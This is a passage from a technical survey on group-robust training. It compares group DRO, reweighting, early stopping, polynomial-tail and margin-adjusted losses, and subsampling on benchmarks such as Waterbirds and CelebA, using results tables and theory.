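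Sagawa and colleagues tested that by tuning ERM, fixed weights and group DRO over the same penalties and choosing the best epoch for each on validation data. For the fixed weights, they sampled every group equally often. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with a wider search, running 50 random combinations of settings per method and dataset, five times each. It also added CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not.

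| Dataset | Study | ERM | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Waterbirds | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | Sagawa and colleagues | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| CelebA | Idrissi and colleagues | 79.7 | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | Sagawa and colleagues | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |
| MultiNLI | Idrissi and colleagues | 67.6 | 69.6 | 78.0 |
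| CivilComments | Idrissi and colleagues | 61.3 | 72.0 | 69.9 |

Group DRO has a clear advantage over fixed weights only on MultiNLI, where it leads by 12.9 points in one study and 8.4 in the other. In the first study, it also leads by 3.4 points on Waterbirds, about two standard errors, and by 5.6 points on CelebA, about one and a half. However, group DRO could use group adjustments in that study, while the fixed weights could not. Without adjustments, it had reached 84.6% on Waterbirds at the same strong penalty, although Sagawa and colleagues had not chosen the best epoch in that run. The second study used no adjustments, and the differences between the two methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments were within the variation between runs.

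On MultiNLI, the fixed weights that Sagawa and colleagues used overemphasized the smallest group at the expense of the others. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the spurious attribute in this dataset is too weak for full balancing to help. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features anyway, and equal group weights discount too much of the data to remove a mild correlation. Group DRO can correct for it less drastically.

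Weights based on group frequency may also be a weak baseline. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyzes a weighted loss for retraining only the last layer of a network and finds that the best weights depend on the size of the model relative to the data. In a simulation with two classes, one with 20% of the examples, weights that accounted for this gave a much lower worst-class error than the weights that would be best with unlimited data.

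On Waterbirds and CelebA, the gap between the two studies' ERM results is larger than the gap between group DRO and fixed weights within either study. With the wider search, ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, 1.6 points below group DRO. Part of the large gain that Sagawa and colleagues attribute to group DRO with a strong penalty therefore depends on how thoroughly they tuned ERM. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only the default penalty of 0.0001 and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets fell by 10.3 points for group DRO, 12 for fixed weights and 9.4 for ERM.

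A strong penalty isn't always necessary, however. Idrissi and colleagues' best group DRO run on Waterbirds used a penalty of 1.0, as Sagawa and colleagues did, but their best run on CelebA used the default penalty of 0.0001 and a low learning rate. The CelebA run reached its worst-group accuracy of 86.9% after about 15 of 60 passes over the data.

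## Early stopping and the choice of when to stop

A strong weight penalty works by keeping the network from fitting all its training data. Stopping training early does the same without changing the objective. Sagawa and colleagues tried this with the default settings from their first experiment. They trained ResNet50 for one epoch, instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and BERT for three epochs on MultiNLI instead of 20. With 128 images per batch, one epoch on Waterbirds is about 38 parameter updates.

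| Dataset | Method | Average accuracy, test | Worst-group accuracy, training | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 93.8 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 93.2 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | ERM | 94.6 | 14.2 | 25.0 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 91.8 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 82.8 | 78.6 | 66.0 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 81.4 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

Group DRO's worst-group test accuracy was 79 points higher than ERM's on Waterbirds, 63 points higher on CelebA and 12 points higher on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was lower by 0.6, 2.8 and 1.4 points.

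The first two gains overstate the benefit of group DRO because they compare it with ERM after one pass, which did much worse than ERM at convergence. After one pass over Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified only 4 of the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, so it had hardly begun to fit the exceptions. Compared with ERM at convergence, early-stopped group DRO gained 26 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA. Even the converged baseline is weak, since Idrissi and colleagues got much better results from ERM with a wider hyperparameter search.

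The MultiNLI result is more informative. ERM's worst-group test accuracy was about 66% after three passes and after 20, and a stronger weight penalty had not helped ERM or group DRO. After 20 passes, worst-group accuracy was more than 30 points lower on test data than on training data for both methods. After three passes, the difference was 12.6 points for ERM and 5.6 for group DRO.

Fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes over the training data because average test accuracy levels off quickly. Sagawa and colleagues found that training to convergence gave equally high average accuracy, so someone tracking only the average would see no harm in continuing.

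On the two image datasets, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was higher on test data than in training. Training accuracy was probably recorded during the single pass, while the network was still improving, so it is hard to compare with test accuracy. The paper also reports that group adjustments helped in early-stopped runs, but it leaves a closer study for later because the group losses have not settled when training stops.

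### Why weights matter before convergence

The proofs about implicit bias describe the end point of training, but group weights can still change the order in which a network learns things before then. Zhao and Thrampoulidis derive this order for a simplified model in which a linear classifier trains together with free feature vectors.

Suppose there are two large classes and two small ones, and each large class has $R$ times as many examples as a small one. The matrix of correct labels, once centered, splits into three independent patterns:

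- the distinction between the two large classes,
- the distinction between large and small classes,
- the distinction between the two small classes.

Each pattern has a singular value $\sigma_i$, which measures how strongly the pattern appears in the labels. If the small classes have one example each, the three singular values are $\sqrt{R}$, $\sqrt{(R+1)/2}$ and 1. A distinction between large classes has a larger singular value because more examples show it.

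Let $s_i$ be the strength of pattern $i$ in the model's outputs. If training starts from very small parameters that are aligned with the patterns, each pattern develops on its own:

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt}=2\,\lambda_i\,s_i\,(\sigma_i-s_i).$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the effective weight, a weighted average of the loss weights of the examples that show the pattern. Without weighting it is 1. While $s_i$ is tiny, the bracket is close to $\sigma_i$ and the pattern grows exponentially at the rate $2\lambda_i\sigma_i$. Growth stops when $s_i$ reaches $\sigma_i$, whatever the value of $\lambda_i$, so the weights affect only the time that the model takes to learn a pattern:

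$$T_i\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\lambda_i\,\sigma_i}.$$

The alignment at the start is a strong assumption, but simulations from small random starting points behaved in much the same way.

For an imbalance of $R=10$, the formula gives the following learning times, relative to the time for telling the two large classes apart.

| Distinction | No weights | Weights of one over the square root of class size | Weights of one over class size |
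|---|---|---|---|
| Large from large | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Large from small | 1.35 | 1.13 | 0.74 |
| Small from small | 3.16 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Without weights, the model takes about 3.2 times as long to tell the small classes apart as it does to tell the large ones apart. With square-root weights, the two times match exactly, but the model learns to distinguish large classes from small ones 13% later. This delay never exceeds 41%, however large the imbalance.

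Zhao and Thrampoulidis analyze only the square-root weights. The last column applies their formula to full inverse-frequency weights, which overcorrect, so the model learns the small classes first.

The benefit of stopping early follows from these times. If one unit is the time the unweighted model needs to tell the small classes apart, then at half a unit it has learned the other two distinctions but still confuses the small classes. A model with square-root weights that average one has learned all three distinctions by 0.43 units. Soon after one unit, both models give the same outputs, so the weights no longer matter.

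Their experiment with handwritten digits, which had the same imbalance of 10, matched the predicted order but not the predicted times. In the unweighted network, the last distinction took 4.6 times as long to learn as the first, and the second came much later than the formula predicts. The weighted network used inverse-frequency weights, for which the formula predicts that small classes are learned first, but it learned all the distinctions at about the same time. It also used logarithmic loss and the Adam optimizer, neither of which the theory covers.

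On test images, the unweighted network began to improve on the small classes only after about 100 steps, while the weighted one improved much earlier. The weighted network classified the small classes correctly from the start when they were 0 and 1, but took longer when they were 2 and 3. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggest that 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart. Weighting sped up learning of the small classes for every choice of digits they tried.

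These results concern small classes, whereas the small groups in Waterbirds are exceptions to a spurious correlation. The simplified model has no inputs, so it can't represent a classifier that relies on the background. The memorization account may fill this gap. Early in training, a network has not yet memorized the exceptions, so equal group weights should keep it from relying on the background, as they do in a small model. ERM instead weights every picture equally, and the background predicts the right label for 95% of them. This would explain why the two objectives gave such different results after 38 updates, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

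### Choosing the epoch

The runs with one or three passes had a fixed length. When Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO against fixed weights, they instead kept the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. This requires group labels for the validation examples as well as the training examples.

Choosing when to stop also requires enough validation examples from the smallest group. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 pictures with balanced backgrounds. If waterbirds are as common there as in the training set, about 140 of the pictures show waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in training. If the backgrounds were as skewed as in the training set, there would be only about 14 such pictures, and a single mistake would change the measured accuracy for that group by about seven percentage points.

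Average accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing when to stop training. With group DRO, the converged model has higher average test accuracy than the early-stopped one on all three datasets, by 4.2 points on Waterbirds, 2.9 on CelebA and 0.6 on MultiNLI. Choosing between them by average accuracy would therefore favor the converged model, even though its worst-group accuracy is lower by 9 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI.

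*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured this loss more systematically. The study trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. On six of the datasets, it compared stopping rules against an oracle that picks the point with the best worst-group accuracy. The table gives the loss in worst-group test accuracy, in points, for three of the rules.

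| Stop at the highest | CelebA | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | CivilComments | Mean over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The loss from stopping by average accuracy varied a lot between models, with a standard deviation of 25 points on CheXpert. Stopping by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class the model classifies worst, did much better and needs no group labels. Yang and colleagues conclude that group labels in the validation set may be unnecessary if the selection rule is good.

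That conclusion depends on the data. Worst-class accuracy is a good substitute when the worst group makes up much of its class or when the whole class does badly. Four of the six datasets have a large class imbalance, which favors the rule. The rule is less sensitive to a small group inside an otherwise easy class. Suppose a network correctly classifies 99% of waterbirds on water and 6.7% of waterbirds on land. If the validation set is as skewed as the training set, its accuracy on waterbirds is still about 94%. CelebA, where only 6% of blond people are men, had the largest loss of the six under this rule.

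Choosing when to stop by worst-group accuracy has its own drawback. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. For example, a model can become more accurate on a rare group of sick patients by labeling more patients sick, but it then mislabels more healthy patients. They consider this especially worrying in medical diagnosis.

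Group-labeled validation data are still standard in research. *ProME* (2026) presents a method that constructs its own training environments instead of using group labels in the training set, but its benchmarks assume that the validation set has group labels for choosing the model.

### Comparisons with well-tuned ERM

If the choice of epoch and settings matters this much, some of the reported gains over ERM may come from the tuning rather than the objective. Several large benchmarks therefore tuned all methods equally, and ERM does well in most of them.

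Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs and cartoons of the same objects. They trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times.

When settings were chosen on held-out data from the training domains, ERM had an average test accuracy of 67.0% and group DRO 65.5%. With two other ways of choosing settings, ERM led group DRO by 2.0 and 0.5 points. None of the eight alternatives to ERM beat it by more than one point on average under any of the three methods.

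This is weak evidence against group DRO as Sagawa and colleagues use it. The groups were the training domains, and the test data came from a new domain. Group DRO protects against new mixtures of known groups, and a new domain isn't such a mixture. In addition, about three quarters of the 1.5-point deficit comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where group DRO was 7.5 points behind.

The more relevant result is on Colored MNIST, the one dataset where the relation between image and label changes across domains. With settings chosen on training-domain data, ERM and group DRO both scored 52.0%. With settings chosen on data like the test data, ERM scored 58.5%, group DRO 61.2%, and invariant risk minimization 70.2%. The objectives differed only when the selection data resembled the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and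 this applies to the stopping epoch too.

WILDS, a 2021 benchmark by Koh and others, covers both unseen domains and changes in the mix of known groups. Yang and colleagues point out that it evaluated only four methods on five datasets, and they designed their own benchmark to be broader. Their main results are for the setting where neither the training nor the validation data has group labels, so group DRO has to treat each class as a group.

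Even so, its mean worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets was 64.5%, compared with 59.9% for ERM. It beat ERM on seven datasets and did worse on five. Three datasets account for almost all of the gain: CheXpert (from 41.7% to 74.7%), CelebA (from 57.6% to 68.3%) and another chest X-ray dataset (from 50.1% to 59.2%). On MultiNLI, group DRO on classes reached 64.1% and ERM 66.4%. Sampling each class equally often did about as well as group DRO, with a mean of 64.3%.

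Yang and colleagues explain this pattern by the type of shift. Across the methods they tested, they found consistent gains for spurious correlations and class imbalance. They found little or no gain when an attribute was rare but unrelated to the label, and none when it was missing from the training data. They also report that group labels in the training data greatly improve the methods that use them, including group DRO. Their results therefore show that group DRO loses much of its benefit without group labels, but they don't show that it fails when it has them.

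A more recent benchmark is less favorable. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers on data from two sources, such as clinical notes from two sites. In the training data, 80% of the texts from one source and 20% from the other had the positive label. These shares were reversed in the main test set. They tuned each method with 16 random combinations of settings, kept the checkpoint with the best worst-group validation accuracy and repeated each run with five random seeds.

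| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Mortality from clinical notes | Hate speech | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83 | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| Group DRO | 84 | 36 | 50 | 57 |
| Downsampling | 87 | 47 | 61 | 65 |

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy under the reversed shares was no better than ERM's, while discarding examples until source and label were unrelated gained eight points. On three further datasets, where the attribute was sex, race or text genre, most methods again had small and inconsistent gains over ERM. Tan and colleagues also tracked ERM's accuracy under the reversed shares throughout training. It never came close to its accuracy on data with the original shares, so stopping earlier would not have closed the gap.

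These figures seem to contradict the early-stopping results of Sagawa and colleagues, probably because the two studies define groups differently. Reversing the shares changes how many texts of each label come from each source, but not what the texts in any combination of label and source look like, so a fixed classifier's accuracy on each combination should stay the same. Yet Tan and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly with the strength of the shift, which explained 86% to 97% of its variation. Their groups were therefore most likely the two sources, each containing both labels.

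When the groups are the text sources, group DRO does not discourage reliance on the spurious correlation. A classifier that guesses the label from the source is right for 80% of the training texts in each source, so neither source is the worst group. Choosing when to stop by validation accuracy on each source would favor the same shortcut if the validation data had the same label proportions in each source as the training data. Group DRO can correct for a spurious attribute only if its groups separate the examples that follow the correlation from those that break it. The validation groups used to decide when to stop must separate them too.

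## Loss functions in which group weights keep their effect

Weight penalties and early stopping preserve the effect of group weights by keeping the network from fitting its training data completely. Another approach changes the loss function and lets the network fit all the data. Logarithmic loss has an exponential tail (about $e^{-m}$ for a high score $m$), so multiplying it by a group weight only amounts to shifting the score by a constant. The loss also depends on the score in the same way for every group, so in the limit training gives all groups the same margin. Changing either property can make the final classifier depend on the groups.

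### Polynomial tails

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replaced the exponential tail with one that falls much more slowly:

$$\ell_{\alpha,\beta}(m)=\begin{cases}\ell_{\text{left}}(m) & \text{if } m<\beta,\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{[m-(\beta-1)]^{\alpha}} & \text{if } m\ge\beta.\end{cases}$$

The loss is a rescaled logarithmic loss for scores below $\beta$, and $\alpha$ sets how fast its tail falls above $\beta$. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, an example with a score of 10 has a loss of 0.1, compared with 0.000045 under the logarithmic loss.

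In this tail a weight rescales the score instead of shifting it. With $\beta=1$,

$$\frac{w}{m^{\alpha}}=\frac{1}{\big(m/w^{1/\alpha}\big)^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the inverse-frequency weights for Waterbirds divide the score of a waterbird on land by 62 relative to a landbird's, whether the score is 5 or 5,000. Under logarithmic loss, the same weights lower the score by only 4.1.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a linear model on separable data, gradient descent with small enough steps converges in direction to the unit vector that minimizes

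$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i}{m_i(\theta)^{\alpha}}$$

among the classifiers that get every training example right. The weights appear in this sum, so they affect the final classifier. The starting point, $\beta$ and $\ell_{\text{left}}$ do not, because every score eventually ends up far out in the tail. Zhai and colleagues point out that their own theorem extends the result to weights that change during training, provided they settle at positive limits.

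In the earlier two-point example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 with $\alpha=1$ lead to the direction $(0.79,-0.58,0.20)$, where the first point's score is 2.6 times the second's. Under logarithmic loss, this ratio tends to one.

### How large the weights have to be

Wang and colleagues also studied when the weighted classifier does better on new data. Their model has two classes, and the larger has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the smaller. The classes are equally common at test time. The inputs have so many dimensions that the noise in any two examples is almost orthogonal, so an example's score depends mainly on its own contribution to the updates.

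With the loss $w/m$, an example with score $m$ contributes an amount proportional to $w/m^2$ to the classifier's update at each step, so its score becomes proportional to $w^{1/3}$. The small class has $\tau$ times fewer examples, so each of them needs a score $\tau$ times as high for the class to influence the classifier equally. This requires $w=\tau^3$, far more than the usual inverse-frequency weight of $\tau$. For an imbalance of 10 the weight is 1,000, and for the 62-to-1 imbalance in Waterbirds it would be about 240,000.

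With weights near $\tau^3$, the test error is at most $\exp(-c\,n\|\mu\|^4/(\tau d))$ with high probability, where $\|\mu\|$ is the distance of each class center from the origin, $d$ is the input dimension and $c$ is a constant. If the imbalance is large enough, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least a quarter of the small class on the same kind of data, so its test error is at least 1/8. Wang and colleagues give a scaling of $n$, $d$ and $\tau$ in which the weighted classifier's error goes to zero while the max-margin classifier's error stays above 1/8.

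### Networks trained with a polynomial tail

Wang and colleagues tested the loss on networks that they kept training, without regularization, after the networks reached 100% training accuracy. One task was to tell cats from dogs with ten times as many cats as dogs. The other used 2% of CelebA, which left 33 pictures in the smallest group. The table gives average accuracy on balanced test sets over ten runs. The larger weights are the inverse-frequency weights raised to the power of 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA, the highest powers at which training stayed stable.

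| Dataset | Loss | No weights | Inverse-frequency weights | Larger weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | Logarithmic | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.4 |
| Cats and dogs | Polynomial | 56.4 | 60.4 | 63.0 |
| CelebA | Logarithmic | 79.6 | 79.3 | 78.7 |
| CelebA | Polynomial | 78.5 | 80.7 | 82.7 |

Weights clearly matter under the polynomial loss, where larger weights add 6.6 points on cats and dogs and 4.2 on CelebA. The gain over unweighted logarithmic loss is smaller, 2.5 and 3.1 points, because without weights the polynomial loss does worse than the logarithmic one. Logarithmic loss with inverse-frequency weights and early stopping was also competitive, reaching 62.5% on cats and dogs and 84.9% on CelebA. The abstract's claimed gain of up to 9% comes from comparing a tuned polynomial loss (67.3% on cats and dogs) with weighted logarithmic loss (57.8%), which did worse than the unweighted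 version.

Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 43.1% with logarithmic loss and 53.3% with a tuned polynomial loss. Group DRO reached 60.4% with logarithmic loss and 66.5% with polynomial loss. Discarding examples until the groups were equal in size gave 72.1%, but the standard error was 8.6 points.

The scaling argument suggests that polynomial tails should help group DRO less than they help fixed weights. Group DRO settles where the group losses are equal. If each example's score can grow independently, equal losses mean equal scores, which unweighted training also produces, so the small group gets no extra margin. The 6-point gain on CelebA may come from features that examples share, which this idealized case leaves out, or from training that had not converged.

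### Margins that depend on group size

Margin adjustments instead require a higher score from examples in small groups. In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) derived such a rule for classes by minimizing a bound on generalization error. The margin for a class is inversely proportional to the fourth root of its number of examples, so a class with 100 times fewer examples gets a margin about 3.2 times as large. They also recommended adding class weights only later in training, so that the weights don't disturb the network's initial feature learning.

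Menon and others proposed logit adjustment in 2021. A logit is the raw score a network gives a class before converting the scores into probabilities. According to *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023), the method follows from Bayes' rule and removes the effect of the class proportions by subtracting the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its logit. Suppose 90% of the training examples belong to class A and 10% to class B, and the network gives an input an 80% probability of being A. Dividing each probability by the class frequency gives 0.89 for A and 2 for B, so the adjusted probability of B is 69% after rescaling. The same correction can go into the training loss, where it makes the network learn higher logits for rare classes.

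This correction rests on two assumptions that are doubtful here. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) shows that the unadjusted network has to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. A network that has fitted every training example gives nearly all of them a probability close to one, which is a poor guide to its accuracy on new inputs. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) adds that the examples within each class must have the same distribution in training and test. Waterbirds breaks this condition because its backgrounds are skewed in training and balanced in the test set. Adjusting by class can't correct for the background, so the adjustment has to use the four groups instead.

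Even for plain class imbalance, the training frequencies may not be the right correction. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead divides by the average probability that the trained network gives each class. This added 0.2 to 1.7 points of accuracy to existing methods on two image datasets with many rare classes.

### Additive and multiplicative adjustments

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine these ideas in the vector-scaling loss. For an example in group $g$ with score $m$, it is

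$$w_g\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\iota_g}\,e^{-\Delta_g m}\big),$$

where $w_g$ is an ordinary weight, $\iota_g$ an additive adjustment and $\Delta_g$ a multiplicative one. For large scores the loss is close to $\exp\!\big(-(\Delta_g m-\iota_g-\log w_g)\big)$. The weight and the additive adjustment both shift the score by a constant, whereas $\Delta_g$ multiplies it.

Suppose training has brought the hardest examples of a small group $S$ and a large group $L$ to the same loss. Without weights, their scores satisfy

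$$m_S=\frac{\Delta_L}{\Delta_S}\,m_L+\frac{\iota_S-\iota_L}{\Delta_S}.$$

The table compares an additive adjustment of 4.1 in favor of the small group with a multiplicative one that has $\Delta_S=0.5$ and $\Delta_L=1$.

| Score of the large group | Small group, additive | Ratio | Small group, multiplicative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.1 | 1.82 | 10 | 2 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 1.08 | 100 | 2 |
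| 500 | 504.1 | 1.01 | 1,000 | 2 |

The additive adjustment gives the small group a much larger margin early on, but the ratio between the groups' margins tends to one as the scores grow. The boundary depends only on the relative size of the scores, so the adjustment has no effect on the final classifier. The multiplicative adjustment keeps the ratio at 2. Kini and colleagues prove the general version for linear models on separable data. As the bound on the parameter norm grows to infinity, the classifier that minimizes the vector-scaling loss converges in direction to a max-margin classifier whose margin for the small class is $\Delta_L/\Delta_S$ times its margin for the large class. In the two-point example, requiring twice the margin for the first point gives the direction $(0.77,-0.62,0.15)$.

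Multiplicative adjustments can reduce the small group's influence at the start of training. When all scores are zero, an example's gradient is proportional to $w_g\Delta_g$, so halving $\Delta_S$ has the same effect as halving the small group's weight. Kini and colleagues therefore include an additive adjustment, which raises the small group's gradients early on and then loses its effect.

They tested the group version on Waterbirds with a pretrained ResNet50. They set $\Delta_g$ to the group's size divided by the largest group's size, raised to the power 0.3, so waterbirds on land had to reach 3.5 times the score of landbirds on land. The table gives worst-group accuracy after 300 epochs, averaged over ten runs, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 2.6 points.

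| Adjustment | Without group DRO | With group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 75.2 |
| Additive | 70.1 | 74.3 |
| Multiplicative | 75.4 | 79.9 |
| Both | 76.7 | 78.9 |

These results fit the theory. The additive adjustment alone made almost no difference, while the multiplicative one gained about 7 points without group DRO and 5 with it. That the two methods work together also makes sense, because $\Delta_g$ changes the scores at which the group losses are equal. But even the best result, 79.9%, is below the 84.6% that Sagawa and colleagues reached using group DRO with a strong weight penalty and the 86.0% they reached after a single pass.

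On class imbalance, the experiments contradict the simple version of the theory. Kini and colleagues compared the adjustments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with two patterns of imbalance each, and additive adjustments beat multiplicative ones in all four cases, by 0.3 to 5 points. They tuned the adjustments on the test images, so all the accuracies are probably too high. In Wang and colleagues' cats-and-dogs experiment, where the networks had fitted all their training data, additive adjustments reached 66.9% and multiplicative ones 60.2%, about the same as the 60.5% of unadjusted training.

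The likely explanation is that networks reach perfect training accuracy long before the limit that the theorem describes. While scores are moderate, a constant shift still changes the margins considerably. Multiplicative adjustments also slow training. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, networks with only multiplicative adjustments averaged about 93% training accuracy after 200 passes, compared with 97% for networks with both multiplicative and additive adjustments. After 300 passes, their balanced test accuracies were very close.

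### The cost to the majority

Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime*, calculated how much accuracy the majority group loses when the minority group is given larger margins. Their data have a core signal and a spurious signal that agree in the majority group and disagree in the minority. They fit the smallest-norm linear model whose output on each training example is $y/\Delta_g$ instead of the label $y$, so a smaller $\Delta_g$ requires an output of larger magnitude. Under their assumptions, this model is the same as the max-margin classifier with unequal margins.

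When the two signals are equally strong, the error in group $g$ is approximately

$$\exp\!\left(-C\,\frac{\alpha_g\,n_g\,R^2}{d}\right),\qquad \alpha_g=\frac{n_g/\Delta_g^2}{\sum_h n_h/\Delta_h^2},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, $R$ is the combined squared length of the two signals and $d$ is the dimension. Lai and Muthukumar prove an upper and a lower bound of this form, which differ only in their constants. Earlier work had only upper bounds, which can't show that a method must do badly.

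Take 190 majority and 10 minority examples. The table gives $\alpha_g n_g$, and higher values mean lower error.

| Group | No adjustment ($\Delta_g=1$) | Adjustment by group share ($\Delta_g=n_g/n$) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 180.5 | 9.5 |
| Minority | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The adjustment multiplies the minority's exponent by 19 and divides the majority's by 19. In a simulation with these group sizes, worst-group error fell as the minority's $\Delta$ decreased to 0.05, the minority's share of the data. Below that value, the majority became the worst group. The adjustment gives the minority 19 times the margin of the majority, the same ratio $\tau$ that the cubed weights produce under the polynomial loss. Kini and colleagues used a ratio of 3.5 instead of 62 on Waterbirds.

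In this model, a penalty on the size of the parameters changes only the constants in the error bounds, although it lowered worst-group error somewhat in simulations. Unequal margins keep their effect after interpolation, so the penalty has less to restore than it does for group weights under logarithmic loss. The bounds assume that the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one. This leaves out the hardest case, since large models did the most damage in the simulations of Sagawa and colleagues when the spurious feature was the more informative one. Lai and Muthukumar leave open whether a method that favors solutions other than those with small weights could avoid the trade-off.

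### Tuning and group labels

The theorems cover linear models, and none gives a reliable value for the adjustments in a deep network. Results can depend heavily on how thoroughly researchers search for one. When Wang and colleagues tuned the vector-scaling loss over the published range of settings, it reached 58.6% on cats and dogs. A wider search raised this to 69.3%, two points above their own polynomial loss, for which they searched over both $\alpha$ and the power of the weights. Like group DRO, every version that targets groups needs a group label for each training example.

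The need for larger weights also shows up in a case where ordinary weights still work. The analysis of last-layer retraining in *Thumb on the Scale* assumes more examples than features, so that the classifier usually can't fit them all. Let $\pi$ be the share of the smaller class and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the number of examples. With squared loss, the weight that equalizes the two class errors is

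$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.$$

With $\pi=0.2$ and $\delta=0.2$, the required weight on the smaller class is 7 instead of the usual 4. The paper also reports an experiment that retrained the last layer of a ResNet34 to recognize straight hair, which appears in 21% of CelebA pictures. The best weight there grew as the number of retraining examples fell. As $\delta$ approaches $2\pi$, the required weight goes to infinity, and beyond that point no weight on the smaller class can equalize the errors.

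## Subsampling versus reweighting

Subsampling makes group balancing work in large networks without a new loss function, a weight penalty or early stopping. It discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest, then trains on the remaining examples as usual.

The Waterbirds dataset illustrates three ways of balancing groups. Reweighting keeps all 4,795 training images and gives each of the 56 waterbirds on land 62 times the weight of a landbird on land. A batch of 128 images typically contains only one or two of these waterbirds, each with a very large gradient. Resampling draws images with replacement so that every group is equally likely at each draw, and a batch contains about 32 waterbirds on land. In 4,795 draws, each of them appears about 21 times, but only about 29% of the landbirds on land appear at all. Subsampling chooses 56 images from each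 group before training and never uses the other 4,571.

Subsampling, reweighting and resampling all count every group equally, so for any fixed model they give the same expected loss up to a constant factor. Papers often call resampling "reweighting", as Idrissi and colleagues do, and this is harmless because the two behave alike in the long run. After ten passes through Waterbirds, resampling has used about 97% of the landbirds on land at least once, so a network that trains long enough still has to fit them.

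In the linear case, training tends towards the max-margin classifier, which depends on which examples the model has to fit but not on their weights or sampling probabilities. Subsampling removes some examples, and this changes the classifier if any of them were support vectors.

### The cost of memorizing after subsampling

According to the memorization account, a large model relies on the spurious feature because doing so leaves only the minority examples to memorize. Subsampling removes this advantage. The earlier simulated data has 300 minority examples, 2,700 majority examples, and a spurious feature without noise. Subsampling keeps all the minority examples and 300 of the majority examples. The table gives the number of examples a model has to memorize when it relies on each feature, with a lower limit for the core feature.

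| Standard deviation of the core noise | Spurious feature, before or after subsampling | Core feature, all 3,000 examples | Core feature, 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 1,380 | 276 |
| 1 | 300 | 476 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 68 | 14 |

The size of the weights leads to the same conclusion. If the model puts a weight of $w$ between 0 and 1 on the spurious feature, memorization has to raise the score of each majority example by $1-w$ and that of each minority example by $1+w$. With all 3,000 examples, the cost of memorizing is proportional to

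$$2{,}700\,(1-w)^2+300\,(1+w)^2,$$

which is lowest at $w=0.8$. After subsampling it is proportional to $300(1-w)^2+300(1+w)^2=600\,(1+w^2)$, which is lowest at $w=0$. The max-margin classifier therefore has no reason to use the spurious feature, however large the model is.

Sagawa and colleagues tested subsampling in their 2020 paper, keeping only 3.4% of the CelebA training images and 4.6% of the Waterbirds ones. On both datasets and on their simulated data, worst-group test error fell as the model grew with subsampling, whereas it had risen with reweighting. On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted network, the smallest they tried, had 25.6% and 11.3%. The 10.5-point difference in worst-group error is about two and a half standard errors, given that the test set has only 180 blond men.

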